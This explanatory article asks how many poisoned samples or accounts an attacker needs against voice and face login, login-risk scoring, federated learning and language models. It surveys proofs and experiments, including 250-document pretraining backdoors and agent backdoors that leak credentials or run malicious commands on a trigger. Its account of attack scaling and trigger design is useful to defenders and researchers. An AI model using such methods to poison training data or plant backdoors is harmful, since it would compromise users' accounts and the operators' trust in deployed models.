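# How many accounts an attacker needs to poison a system that learns from its users

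## What the attacker has to control, and why the size of the population might matter

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. Those data shape part of the system's behaviour, so anyone who can add to or alter them has some influence over what it does. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

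Many systems now learn from their users. Phone keyboards learn from typing, voice and face login from recordings and photographs, and software that flags suspicious logins from earlier logins. A service with a hundred million users can't check what each of them sends, so the operator relies on dilution, since most users are honest and one bad contribution among millions should have little effect. Growth makes the service safer if an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, because the same share then means taking over more accounts, but it offers no protection if a fixed number of accounts is enough.

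### How a login system learns

A login system can learn at three levels. A *shared model* is learned from many people's data and applies to everyone. A *template* is the stored record of one person's face, voice or behaviour. *Population statistics* describe how users in general log in, so that the service can tell an odd login from an ordinary one. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) divides biometric login into four phases: development, enrolment, recognition and template updating. The example below follows Ana, a user whose bank offers voice login, through these phases.

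The bank's supplier built the shared model before Ana called. It trained a neural network on recordings of other speakers to turn any recording into a list of numbers, so that two recordings of the same speaker produce similar lists and recordings of different speakers produce different ones. (The list has 512 numbers in both of the systems attacked in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication* (Li, Baird and Lin, 2022).) An attacker could interfere by slipping recordings into the training collection or by changing the names attached to recordings already in it. How hard that is depends on where the data came from. Apple developed the network behind Face ID using over a billion images, including infrared and depth images from studies whose participants had consented, according to its *Facial matching security*. A stranger would struggle to add images to that collection, but a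 model trained on whatever users upload is more exposed.

At *enrolment*, Ana supplies the samples that the bank uses to make her template. A few are enough. Li and colleagues found that Amazon's Alexa asked for four spoken phrases and Apple's Siri for three. Enrolment does not retrain the network, because Ana would have to wait for it to finish. The network converts her recordings into numbers, and the service stores these, or their average, as her template. Someone who replaces half of her recordings on their way to the bank therefore produces an average that lies between two voices, and both speakers may then be able to log in.

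When Ana logs in, the service converts the new recording in the same way and accepts her if the result is similar enough to the template. Because people change, the service may then perform a *template update*. After a successful match, Face ID may use the new measurements for a limited number of further matches. If a match narrowly fails and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID takes another capture and adds it to the enrolled data. Optic ID, the iris login on Apple's headset, updates the template after every successful login, according to Apple's *Biometric security*.

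An attacker can also exploit the way a system updates its stored template of a user's face. Lovisotto and colleagues studied an attacker who stands in front of the sensor and presents a series of altered faces, each close enough to the template to pass, until the template also matches the attacker's own face. Some systems make this harder by asking for more proof of identity before updating. Windows Hello, they report, requires a PIN or password.

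The bank may check more than Ana's voice. In *risk-based authentication* a service also looks at the circumstances of a login, such as the network address and the browser, and asks for further proof when they seem wrong. One method comes from LinkedIn, where Freeman, Jain and colleagues described it in *Who Are You?* (2016). Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested it on 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts at a service of the telecommunications company Telenor. The risk score of user *u* is

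$$R_u=\frac{A_u}{L_u}\times\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{G(x_i)}{H_u(x_i)}$$

Each $x_i$ is one of the $d$ observed features, such as the browser. $G(x_i)$ is its frequency among all logins to the service, and $H_u(x_i)$ is its frequency among Ana's logins. If a browser accounts for 10% of all logins and 90% of Ana's, it multiplies her score by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If it accounts for 10% of all logins but only 1% of hers, it multiplies her score by 10. The fraction in front compares how likely Ana is to be a target, $A_u$, with her share of all logins, $L_u$.

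An attacker might be able to add to the data behind both frequencies, but each added login changes the user's frequency far more than the global one. The average user in the Telenor data had about four data points per feature, so one more accepted login from a new browser would make that browser about a fifth of such a user's history. The attacker would need roughly 316,000 extra logins to give the same browser a 1% share of a global history of 31.3 million logins. Under the current formula, those extra logins would work against the attacker, because making a value more common across the service raises the score of anyone who rarely uses it.

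Other rules make an attacker harder to detect if they behave like other users. Microsoft's Entra service, which manages logins for organisations, has a detector for implausible travel that ignores locations regularly used by other people in the same organisation. The relevant population is then one employer's staff, which may be a few hundred people even if the provider serves many millions. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that compares each user with their own previous 14 days and with the median of a peer group, such as colleagues in the same role. If an attacker is active during those 14 days and nothing flags the activity, it becomes part of the baseline. The design includes rules that keep flagged events out of the baseline, but according to the paper, these only reduce the problem.

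### What poisoning can aim at

A *poisoned sample* is an item of learning data that the attacker wrote, replaced or relabelled. How the attacker uses these samples depends on the goal, and the number needed probably does too.

An *availability attack* makes the system worse for everyone, for instance by locking honest customers out. NIST notes that operators can usually detect this by watching ordinary performance measures, because accuracy drops. A *targeted attack* changes the result only for chosen people or inputs, so overall accuracy barely changes. The stranger who wants to pass as Ana is mounting a targeted attack. A *backdoor* is learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present. In face recognition, researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. To use a backdoor, the attacker must first poison the learning data and later present the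 trigger.

NIST also separates data poisoning from *model poisoning*, in which the attacker alters the model's internal numbers directly. Model poisoning is mostly a concern in *federated learning*, where users' devices, called *clients*, compute changes to a shared model and a server combines them. A malicious client can send a false change without falsifying any data.

### Samples, accounts, devices and connections

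The attacker may have to obtain samples, accounts, devices or connections. An *account* is whatever the service treats as one user, and a *device* is the phone or computer from which that user logs in. A *connection* is the channel between the user and the service. Reading or altering data on it is called *interception*, or a man-in-the-middle attack.

An attack can need a lot of one resource and almost none of another. Cole, Newman and Lin (2021), in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*, mixed four or five of an attacker's photographs into the ten that a user sends at enrolment. In their scenario, the attacker breaks into the victim's home router and waits for the victim to sign up. This attack takes five samples, one account and one connection, and the attacker never touches the victim's phone.

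The *poisoning count* is the number of poisoned samples or accounts, and the *poisoning rate* is that number as a share of the total. The same attack can have very different rates depending on what is counted. Suppose an attacker uses one account to supply five of the ten photographs in a victim's template. The rate is 50% if we count photographs in the template, and 0.0001% if we count accounts at a service with one million users.

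An attacker can create *fake accounts*, perhaps on simulated phones, or *compromise* real people's accounts or devices by taking control of them or altering their data. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, found that research on federated learning was divided between the two. Researchers who study compromised clients assume that the attacker holds under 1% of all clients, because breaking into real phones is costly. Those who study fake clients assume more than 10%, because one machine can run many copies of a free Android emulator. Mozaffari and colleagues doubt that anyone could add that many fake clients to well-defended systems like Google's keyboard or Siri, and worry more about applications built on third-party code. *MPAF* (2022), which introduced an attack that uses only fake clients, gives 0.01% as an example of the compromised share in a real deployment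 with millions of clients.

Fake and compromised accounts differ in what they can reach as well as in price. No number of fake accounts can reach Ana's template. They can influence only the shared model and the population statistics, which she has in common with other users. To reach her template, an attacker needs her account, her device, her connection, or a few minutes in front of her sensor. Mozaffari and colleagues also describe a mixed attacker, who compromises a few real clients and uses their data to make many fake ones more convincing.

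### The claim that attackers will not control many accounts

A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and designers build defences against it. Every threat model for poisoning includes a guess about how much the attacker controls, and Li and colleagues make theirs explicit. They tested a detector with 5% and then 10% of voice accounts under attack, and it caught a somewhat smaller share at the higher rate. They argue that attackers are unlikely to compromise a large share of accounts, such as more than 50%, because this takes significant resources and raises the chance of being caught while intercepting traffic.

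*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) makes a similar argument about federated learning. An attacker has to break into devices, run them as a network and perhaps pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone able to control a double-digit percentage of the devices, such as an insider at the app's maker, could probably take over the server instead.

Both arguments are plausible, since it is hard to imagine an attacker intercepting half of a bank's customers. But an attacker who can't reach 50% of accounts might still reach 5%, or just one, and Li and colleagues don't estimate the cost per account or the probability of capturing one. Their argument also fits only part of their own threat model. At enrolment, the attacker intercepts traffic, which takes a separate effort for each victim. To poison the shared model, however, the attacker gets into the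 training database and relabels recordings there, and one break-in could reach any number of accounts. The claim can be divided into four questions that evidence can settle separately.

1. Does the attacker need a large share? For one person's template, plainly not. For the shared model the answer is open at this point, and it may differ between targeted and availability attacks.
2. Is a large share expensive? The bill is roughly the number of accounts times the price of each, and fake and compromised accounts sell at different prices. A database break-in does not follow this formula at all.
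3. Does anyone notice? Suppose that each interception has an independent probability *q* of being noticed. The chance that at least one of *n* gives the attacker away is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at one in a thousand, a single victim is a small risk, a thousand victims bring the chance to 63%, and fifty thousand make it a near certainty. That supports the claim for attacks that proceed victim by victim, provided that someone acts on the first alarm. Automatic detectors add their own chance of discovery. Two figures describe them: *recall*, the share of attacked accounts that a detector flags, and the *false positive rate*, the share of normal accounts that it flags by mistake.
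4. Is interception the only way in? The account above already contains others: fake sign-ups, malware on a phone, ordinary logins that feed the statistics, a face in front of a sensor. Face ID data never leaves the device, according to Apple, so an eavesdropper on the network would have no enrolment data to replace, while a person holding the phone might still influence the template.

### From rates to counts

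Published experiments mostly report rates, and attackers have to acquire counts. The conversion is simple, but the results are easy to underestimate.

| Accounts at the service | 0.1% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 5 million | 50 million |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 50 million | 500 million |

A rate that sounds negligible can require a large number of accounts. At a service with a billion accounts, 0.1% is a million, twice the 500,000 that make up half of a service with one million. Even the 0.01% in *MPAF* is 100,000 accounts. If poisoning a shared model takes a fixed rate, the largest services have a strong natural defence against attackers who must pay for each account, and the claim by Li and colleagues holds at rates well below 50%.

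The experiments behind such rates used far smaller populations. One of the training sets in Li and colleagues' study held 1,172 speakers, so 5% was about 59 people. If the attack's success depends on the share of speakers poisoned, the equivalent among a billion accounts is 50 million, but if it depends on the number, the equivalent is still about 59. The experiment cannot show which matters, because it raised the rate from 5% to 10% without changing the total number of speakers. Settling the question takes either a proof that the result depends on only one of the two quantities, or an experiment that increases the amount of honest data while keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed.

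## What has been proved about the number of poisoned samples

Some proofs show that an attacker must poison a constant share of the training data. Others show that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough, however large the dataset, and a few show that the number needed grows, but more slowly than the dataset. Which result applies depends mostly on whether the attacker wants errors everywhere or in one chosen place.

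### Errors across the whole population

The oldest limit concerns availability attacks. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives labelled examples, a fixed share of which come from an adversary. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $e$ once that share reaches

$$\frac{e}{1+e}$$

The limit on the poisoned share is 9.1% for an error of 10% and 0.99% for an error of 1%. A service that wants at most 1% errors therefore has to keep the poisoned share below about 1%, which is 10,000 samples in a million or 1 million in 100 million.

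An invented example shows why. A service is learning to tell legitimate logins from fraudulent ones, and the only hard cases are logins from hotels and data centres. Either the hotel logins are legitimate and the data-centre logins fraudulent, or the reverse. The service collects 1,000 honest examples of legitimate logins, 900 from home networks and 100 from whichever hard place is legitimate. The attacker adds 100 false examples from the other place, so in either case the service holds 900 home, 100 hotel and 100 data-centre logins, all labelled legitimate. The attacker does the same to the fraudulent examples. The data is now identical in both cases, so in at least one of them the service will misjudge a tenth of the legitimate logins or a tenth of the fraudulent ones. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 examples under each label, or 9.1%.

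The limit holds for any algorithm, any amount of data and any amount of computing power. It also covers nearly every set of rules that a learner might choose from, since the proof needs only two rules that overlap in the way the hotel and data-centre rules do. But it assumes a worst case, in which Kearns and Li's adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of the honest data and the internal state of the learner, and the honest data contain a hard case that occurs at exactly the frequency the attack needs. A real service may have easier data and a less informed attacker, and could then tolerate a higher share of poisoned samples. If the errors are random mislabellings rather than deliberate, learners for some kinds of rule can tolerate any rate below 50%.

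Kearns and Li also proved that if the poisoned share stays below $e/4$ and the set of candidate rules is finite, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the data will succeed, given enough data and time. Between $e/4$ and the limit, more data may help. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a minimum for the number of examples needed when the poisoned share is $\Delta$ below the limit. The main term is $e/\Delta^2$, so halving the distance quadruples that term. A service that grows can therefore tolerate a poisoned share closer to the limit, but not one above it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the same limit in several models of adversarial data, where the best achievable error is roughly the poisoned share.

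### Errors on one chosen input

An attacker who wants one particular input misjudged can aim every poisoned sample at that input. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) studied an adversary who sees the test input and then replaces a share $\eta$ of the training data. They proved that, if some candidate rule fits the honest data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is on the order of $d\eta$. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination. A system that can learn more independent facts has a larger $d$, so a targeted attack that replaces the same share of its data can cause more error.

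*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) explains this with coins. Suppose the training data are a million tosses of 1,000 coins, about 1,000 tosses each. If one coin always lands heads, an attacker can reverse the prediction for it by altering just over 500 of its tosses, which is 0.05% of all the data but half of the data about that coin.

An attacker can do more damage when the data are noisy, meaning that even the best rule makes some mistakes. Login data are surely noisy, because honest people sometimes log in from unusual places. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that with noisy data the attacker can add an error on the order of $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $d\eta$ is 1%, the added error is about 10%. A learner can keep the added error to that level only if it makes some of its choices at random.

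When $d$ is fixed, these results are still about the share of samples that are poisoned. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, proved that learning remains possible if the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the dataset. If it grows in proportion, the adversary may be able to push the expected error to 100%. But $d$ can grow with the service. If every new user is a new coin, a service with 100 million users has no more tosses per coin than a service with 1,000, and the number of poisoned samples needed to reverse one prediction stays the same.

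### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a formula that starts from how hard a prediction is to learn. Take one input, and let $n$ be the smallest number of clean samples from which any learner can get it right with some fixed probability. If the full dataset has $N$ samples, some of them perhaps poisoned, the conjecture is that the best possible defence tolerates on the order of

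$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned samples. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, and can both insert and remove samples, can reduce the learner to guessing. The intuition is that when $N/n$ samples are poisoned, a random selection of $n$ samples contains one of them on average, so the learner never gets a clean look at the task.

If a prediction takes $n$ clean samples to learn, the tolerable share of poisoned samples is about $1/n$, however large the dataset. This share varies widely between predictions because $n$ does. In a dataset of 1,000,000 samples, if a prediction takes 50 clean samples to learn, the tolerable number of poisoned samples is on the order of 20,000, or 2%. If it takes 100,000 clean samples, perhaps because the relevant case is very rare, the number is on the order of 10, or 0.001%.

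One half of the claim is well established. A defender can withstand on the order of $N/n$ poisoned samples with a method called Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the data into $N/n$ groups, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. An inserted sample lands in one group and can change at most one vote. With $n$ = 50 there are 20,000 models. If 90% of them are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, the attacker has to change about 8,000 votes. With $n$ = 100,000 there are only ten models, and the vote can withstand about four poisoned samples. Because a smaller $n$ allows more models, Wang and colleagues strengthened the defence in practice by training the models on artificially varied copies of the images, so that each could learn from less data. This doubled the number of poisoned samples that the vote could provably withstand on a standard set of small photographs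 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs.

The other half, that no defence can do better, is the conjecture. Wang and colleagues proved it for three simplified tasks: matching known clusters to their names, memorising unrelated facts, and sorting points from evenly spread bell-shaped clouds. They also proved two general theorems about telling one distribution of data from another. If $\delta$ is the statistical distance between them, a learner needs at least about $1/\delta$ samples to tell them apart, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing, on average, $\delta N$ of $N$ samples.

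The theorems leave a gap, because a learner may need far more than $1/\delta$ samples. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 4,100 tosses to establish with 90% confidence that heads is likelier, so for a million tosses $N/n$ is about 240. But an attacker would have to relabel about 10,000 tosses to wipe out the majority for heads. The formula greatly underestimates how many samples an attacker must poison in close calls like this one, so it is safer to apply it to inputs that have a clear right answer.

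Wang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if the attacker would sometimes have succeeded without doing anything, replacing on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ of the $N$ training samples is enough. That is about 1,000 samples in a million and 10,000 in 100 million, so the share falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The number of heads in $N$ coin tosses varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ by chance, and an attacker can imitate this variation by replacing a similar number of samples.

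The conjecture also concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) criticises its use for availability attacks, because the samples that make one prediction wrong may not affect another. Ten samples might be enough to make the system misidentify Ana without making it misidentify anyone else.

### Backdoors from a single sample

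A backdoor attacker can choose an input that honest users never produce. An earlier proof by Manoj and Blum, which Peinemann and colleagues review in the paper discussed next, gives a number of poisoned samples that is enough for such an attack regardless of the size of the dataset. The proof applies to linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs, when the honest data leave some of the available dimensions unused. For inputs of 512 numbers, like those in the voice systems that Li and colleagues attacked, and a backdoor that works 95% of the time, the formula gives roughly 10,000 samples, up to a constant factor.

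Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned sample can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear classification, linear regression and ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. The attacker picks a random direction in input space and adds one sample far out in that direction, with a label of their choice. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to all the honest data, so honest samples hardly affect what the model learns about that direction. The attacker later adds a multiple of the poisoned sample to any input, and the model gives the chosen answer.

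The attacker doesn't have to see any of the training data, but does need to know:

- the maximum size $R$ of an honest input and the number of training samples $N$;
- the type of model, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the range of the model's outputs;
- for regression, the poisoned model's answers to queries;
- for neural networks, a bound on how sharply the output changes near the poisoned sample.

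The single sample has to be large. For linear classification its size $r$ must satisfy

$$r>\frac{1}{2}\left(N\tau R+\sqrt{N^2\tau^2R^2+\frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

where $C$ is a training setting and $\tau$ measures how far any honest sample lines up with the attacker's direction, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. In a large dataset this comes to about $N\tau R$. With a million samples and $\tau$ at 0.1, the poisoned sample must be 100,000 times as large as the largest honest one. The number of samples stays at one because their size grows instead, and a service that rejects out-of-range inputs would stop this version of the attack.

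That bound is a worst case, and in Peinemann and colleagues' experiments much smaller samples worked every time. If the attacker knows a direction that honest data never use, such as a pixel that is always black, the required size of the sample no longer depends on $N$. For linear models the backdoor then has no effect on honest inputs, so testing accuracy on them would not reveal it. They did not study whether a filter could catch the sample itself. The proof for neural networks has further conditions, including very wide layers and weights that stay near their random starting values, and it is unclear how many deployed networks meet them.

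Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, exactly solved a model with a single artificial neuron to find how strong a trigger must be for a given share of poisoned samples. If the model's internal features are fixed and training only adjusts their weights, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as the poisoning rate to the power −1/2. If training also adapts the features, as in modern networks, the power is −1/4. If the honest data grow a hundredfold while the number of poisoned samples stays fixed, the trigger must therefore be 10 times as strong with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong with learned ones. In a test on handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with learned features and 15% without. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed.

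Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the finding in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) that about 250 documents could backdoor language models of very different sizes. The explanation is only partial, because in their formulas an attacker who cannot strengthen the trigger must still poison a constant fraction of the data, so the number of poisoned samples grows with the dataset. Under these formulas, the number can stay constant only if the trigger gets stronger or was stronger than necessary to begin with.

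### Surveys in which every user adds noise

The population statistics of a login service are averages over users. One way of collecting such averages, *local differential privacy*, gives each account unusual influence. Each user's device adds random noise to its answer before sending it, so the company never learns the true answer. Google and Apple have both deployed such systems. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* how far a group of dishonest users can shift the result.

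In the simplest scheme, each device answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with a probability slightly above one half. The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how slightly, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Because each answer carries so little information, the company has to multiply the signal by $1/\varepsilon$ to recover the true average. It multiplies the attacker's answers too. With $m$ dishonest users out of $n$, the attack shifts the estimate by about

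$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon n}$$

while the noise of the honest users causes an error of about $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})$. The two are equal when $m$ is about $\sqrt{n}$. An attacker needs on the order of 1,000 users out of a million, 10,000 out of 100 million, or 32,000 out of a billion to do as much damage as the noise. Cheu and colleagues proved that no scheme in which each user sends a single message can avoid this.

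Questions with many possible answers are easier to manipulate. With $k$ options, such as the words in a dictionary, $m$ dishonest users out of $n$ can skew the whole distribution by about $m\sqrt{k}/(\varepsilon n)$, and about $\sqrt{nk}$ of them are enough to do more harm than the existing noise. With 100 million users, 100 options and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, 100,000 dishonest users, or 0.1%, can skew the distribution by about 2%. If they lied about their own data but otherwise followed the rules, they could skew it by only 0.1%. Making the results worthless would take a share of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ of all users, here 5%, or 5 million. That share stays the same as the population grows, so the number of dishonest users needed grows in proportion to the population, whereas the number needed to exceed the noise grows only with its square root.

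### How fast accuracy falls

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how much worse a model becomes on ordinary data as the poisoning rate rises. They trained language models on partly corrupted text and found that the damage followed a non-integer power of the rate. They then looked for a mathematical model with the same behavior and found that the power depends on the regime.

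In the smooth regime, a little poison moves the model slightly from its best setting, and damage grows with the square of the poisoning rate. In the other two regimes, rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The system limits the influence of extreme values, which discards some honest information but also reduces the poison's effect. Halder and colleagues assumed that the system chooses the best possible limit. The chance that a value exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a larger $q$ means rarer extremes. If the number of things to be learned grows in proportion to the data, so that each has only a few clean samples, damage grows as the poisoning rate to the power $q/(q+2)$. If the data far outnumber the things to be learned, the power is $2-2/q$.

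The table applies these powers, with $q$ = 2, to an attacker whose number of samples stays fixed while the honest data grow a hundredfold.

| Regime | Power of the poisoning rate | Damage falls by a factor of |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smooth | 2 | 10,000 |
| Few clean samples for each thing learned | 1/2 | 10 |
| Many clean samples for each thing learned | 1 | 100 |

Growth protects average accuracy in all three, but by very different amounts. When there are few clean samples for each item learned, a single poisoned sample ruins any item it affects, and a lower poisoning rate only reduces the number of items affected. When there are many clean samples per item, every item receives some poison, but the clean samples dilute it. The exact results hold for a stylised form of regression, and Halder and colleagues had to add assumptions to connect them with language models. They also measured only general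 quality and did not test backdoors.

### Why a fixed number and a fixed share can both be right

The number of poisoned samples needed depends in each case on how much honest data contradicts them. Suppose that a face-recognition network learns from a million photographs, one per user, and an attacker wants anyone who wears a certain pair of patterned glasses to pass as Ana. If no honest user owns such glasses, every photograph that shows them comes from the attacker, even when the collection grows to 100 million. The network learns more about faces from the new photographs but nothing directly about these glasses. If one honest user in 100,000 owns a pair, the collection has 10 honest photographs of them at first and 1,000 later, and the attacker probably has to add poisoned photographs to match. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy for everyone has to counteract the whole collection,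 including the 99 million new photographs.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture is compatible with the one-poison backdoor because it describes the best possible defence, while Peinemann and colleagues attacked ordinary training. When a prediction takes 50 samples to learn, the conjecture allows for 20,000 poisoned samples in a million. A service that trained 20,000 small models on 50 photographs each, and let them vote, would limit one poisoned photograph to one vote, but it would recognise faces poorly because a network can't learn much about them from 50 photographs. If each network needed 100,000, a million photographs would provide only ten votes, and an attacker who got one effective photograph into each of six groups would have a majority.

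## Experiments on models trained from one collected dataset

Some experiments can separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data, and most of the recent ones used language models. A developer first *pretrains* such a model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, and then *fine-tunes* it on a far smaller set of examples that show how it should respond. Anyone who can publish a web page may get text into the pretraining data. Contractors often write the fine-tuning examples, and some may come from users.

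### A backdoor from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one), so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

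Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the *perplexity* (unpredictability) of each model's output with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

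The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Attacks with 100 documents failed on the smallest model. Those documents were 0.0014% of its data, almost nine times the share that succeeded in the largest model, so a fixed minimum share can't explain which attacks succeed.

Honest data may still have some effect. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and in the main experiment the models grew along with the data, so faster learning could have cancelled out the dilution. A login service is more likely to keep its network the same size while it gains users. The runs with half and double the usual text avoid this problem, and the number of poisoned examples mattered there too, but these runs cover only a fourfold range in the amount of text.

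In a further experiment, the researchers resumed the pretraining of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had already trained on. Training adjusts the model once per batch of data, and the attack needed somewhat more samples when each batch contained more poison. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of adjustments that involve poison. If so, an attacker needs the fewest samples when they are scattered thinly through the data, which is how samples from many separate accounts would probably arrive.

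### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 samples

Fine-tuning is cheaper, so Souly and colleagues could test a wider range of dataset sizes. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. In all three, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. They found the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests.

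The training settings affected the number of poisoned samples needed more than the honest data did. The *learning rate* controls how much each adjustment changes the model. On the dataset of 1,000 samples, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 at the highest learning rate tested to 90 at the lowest. An attacker who doesn't know the operator's settings would therefore have to allow for several times the minimum.

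They also searched for a formula that fits the GPT-3.5 results. With $n$ samples in total, of which $\beta$ are poisoned, the success rate is roughly

$$\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Under this formula, going from 1,000 samples to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned samples needed for a given success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so extending this one to billions of samples would be unwise.

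These experiments are good evidence about simple backdoors. The planted behaviors, producing gibberish and changing language, are easy to learn, and the trigger is a fixed string that appears unchanged in every poisoned sample and every test. The largest model is also much smaller than today's leading ones. Later training can weaken the effect. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but an operator would have to guess what the attacker had planted before choosing such examples.

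### Harder behaviours

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether a few hundred samples would also be enough for more complicated behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned agents, models that carry out actions such as running commands. The backdoor made an agent leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The 161 runs used from 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and from 795 to 3,181 honest ones. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

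This supports the idea that the count matters, but with a minimum several times higher than for gibberish. The amount of honest data varied only fourfold, so this is weaker evidence about dilution than the fine-tuning runs with GPT-3.5. An attacker near the minimum also relies partly on luck. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random starting point had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

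Pallakonda and colleagues also found an upper limit. When poisoned examples outnumbered honest ones, the backdoor often activated without its trigger, which makes it much easier to discover. Among models that learned the backdoor, it activated on at most 2% of ordinary requests in 31 of the 36 trained on no more poisoned examples than honest ones, but in only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than honest ones.

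*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports the largest departure from 250. Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents using clean data. The attack aimed to make the agent run a malicious command whenever it saw a rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of test prompts. Even that figure is generous, because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

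Raising the poison to 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, brought the average to 10.5%. At the same rate, the attack worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was instead any file path containing a certain company's name, including paths that had never appeared in the poison. The number of samples needed evidently depends on the attacker's goal and the trigger, and the clean training that followed may have raised it further. It is hard to say by how much, because the main runs all used one dataset size and the runs with less poison were not repeated.

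Complicated triggers can also raise the number of samples needed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested backdoors that fire only if an input contains every string on a list. With nine strings, some runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 samples, and with ten, most runs failed. An unusual trigger can still work with few samples, though. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that depends on the length of the input and had an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned samples.

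Larger models seem to need less poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file-path trigger succeeded 13.1% of the time in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, all trained on the same amount of data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters required fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. This fits the suspicion that the constant 250 reflects two opposing effects: larger models learn faster from poison, but larger datasets dilute it.

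### Honest data that help the attacker

Adding clean samples can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and answered everyone else in English.

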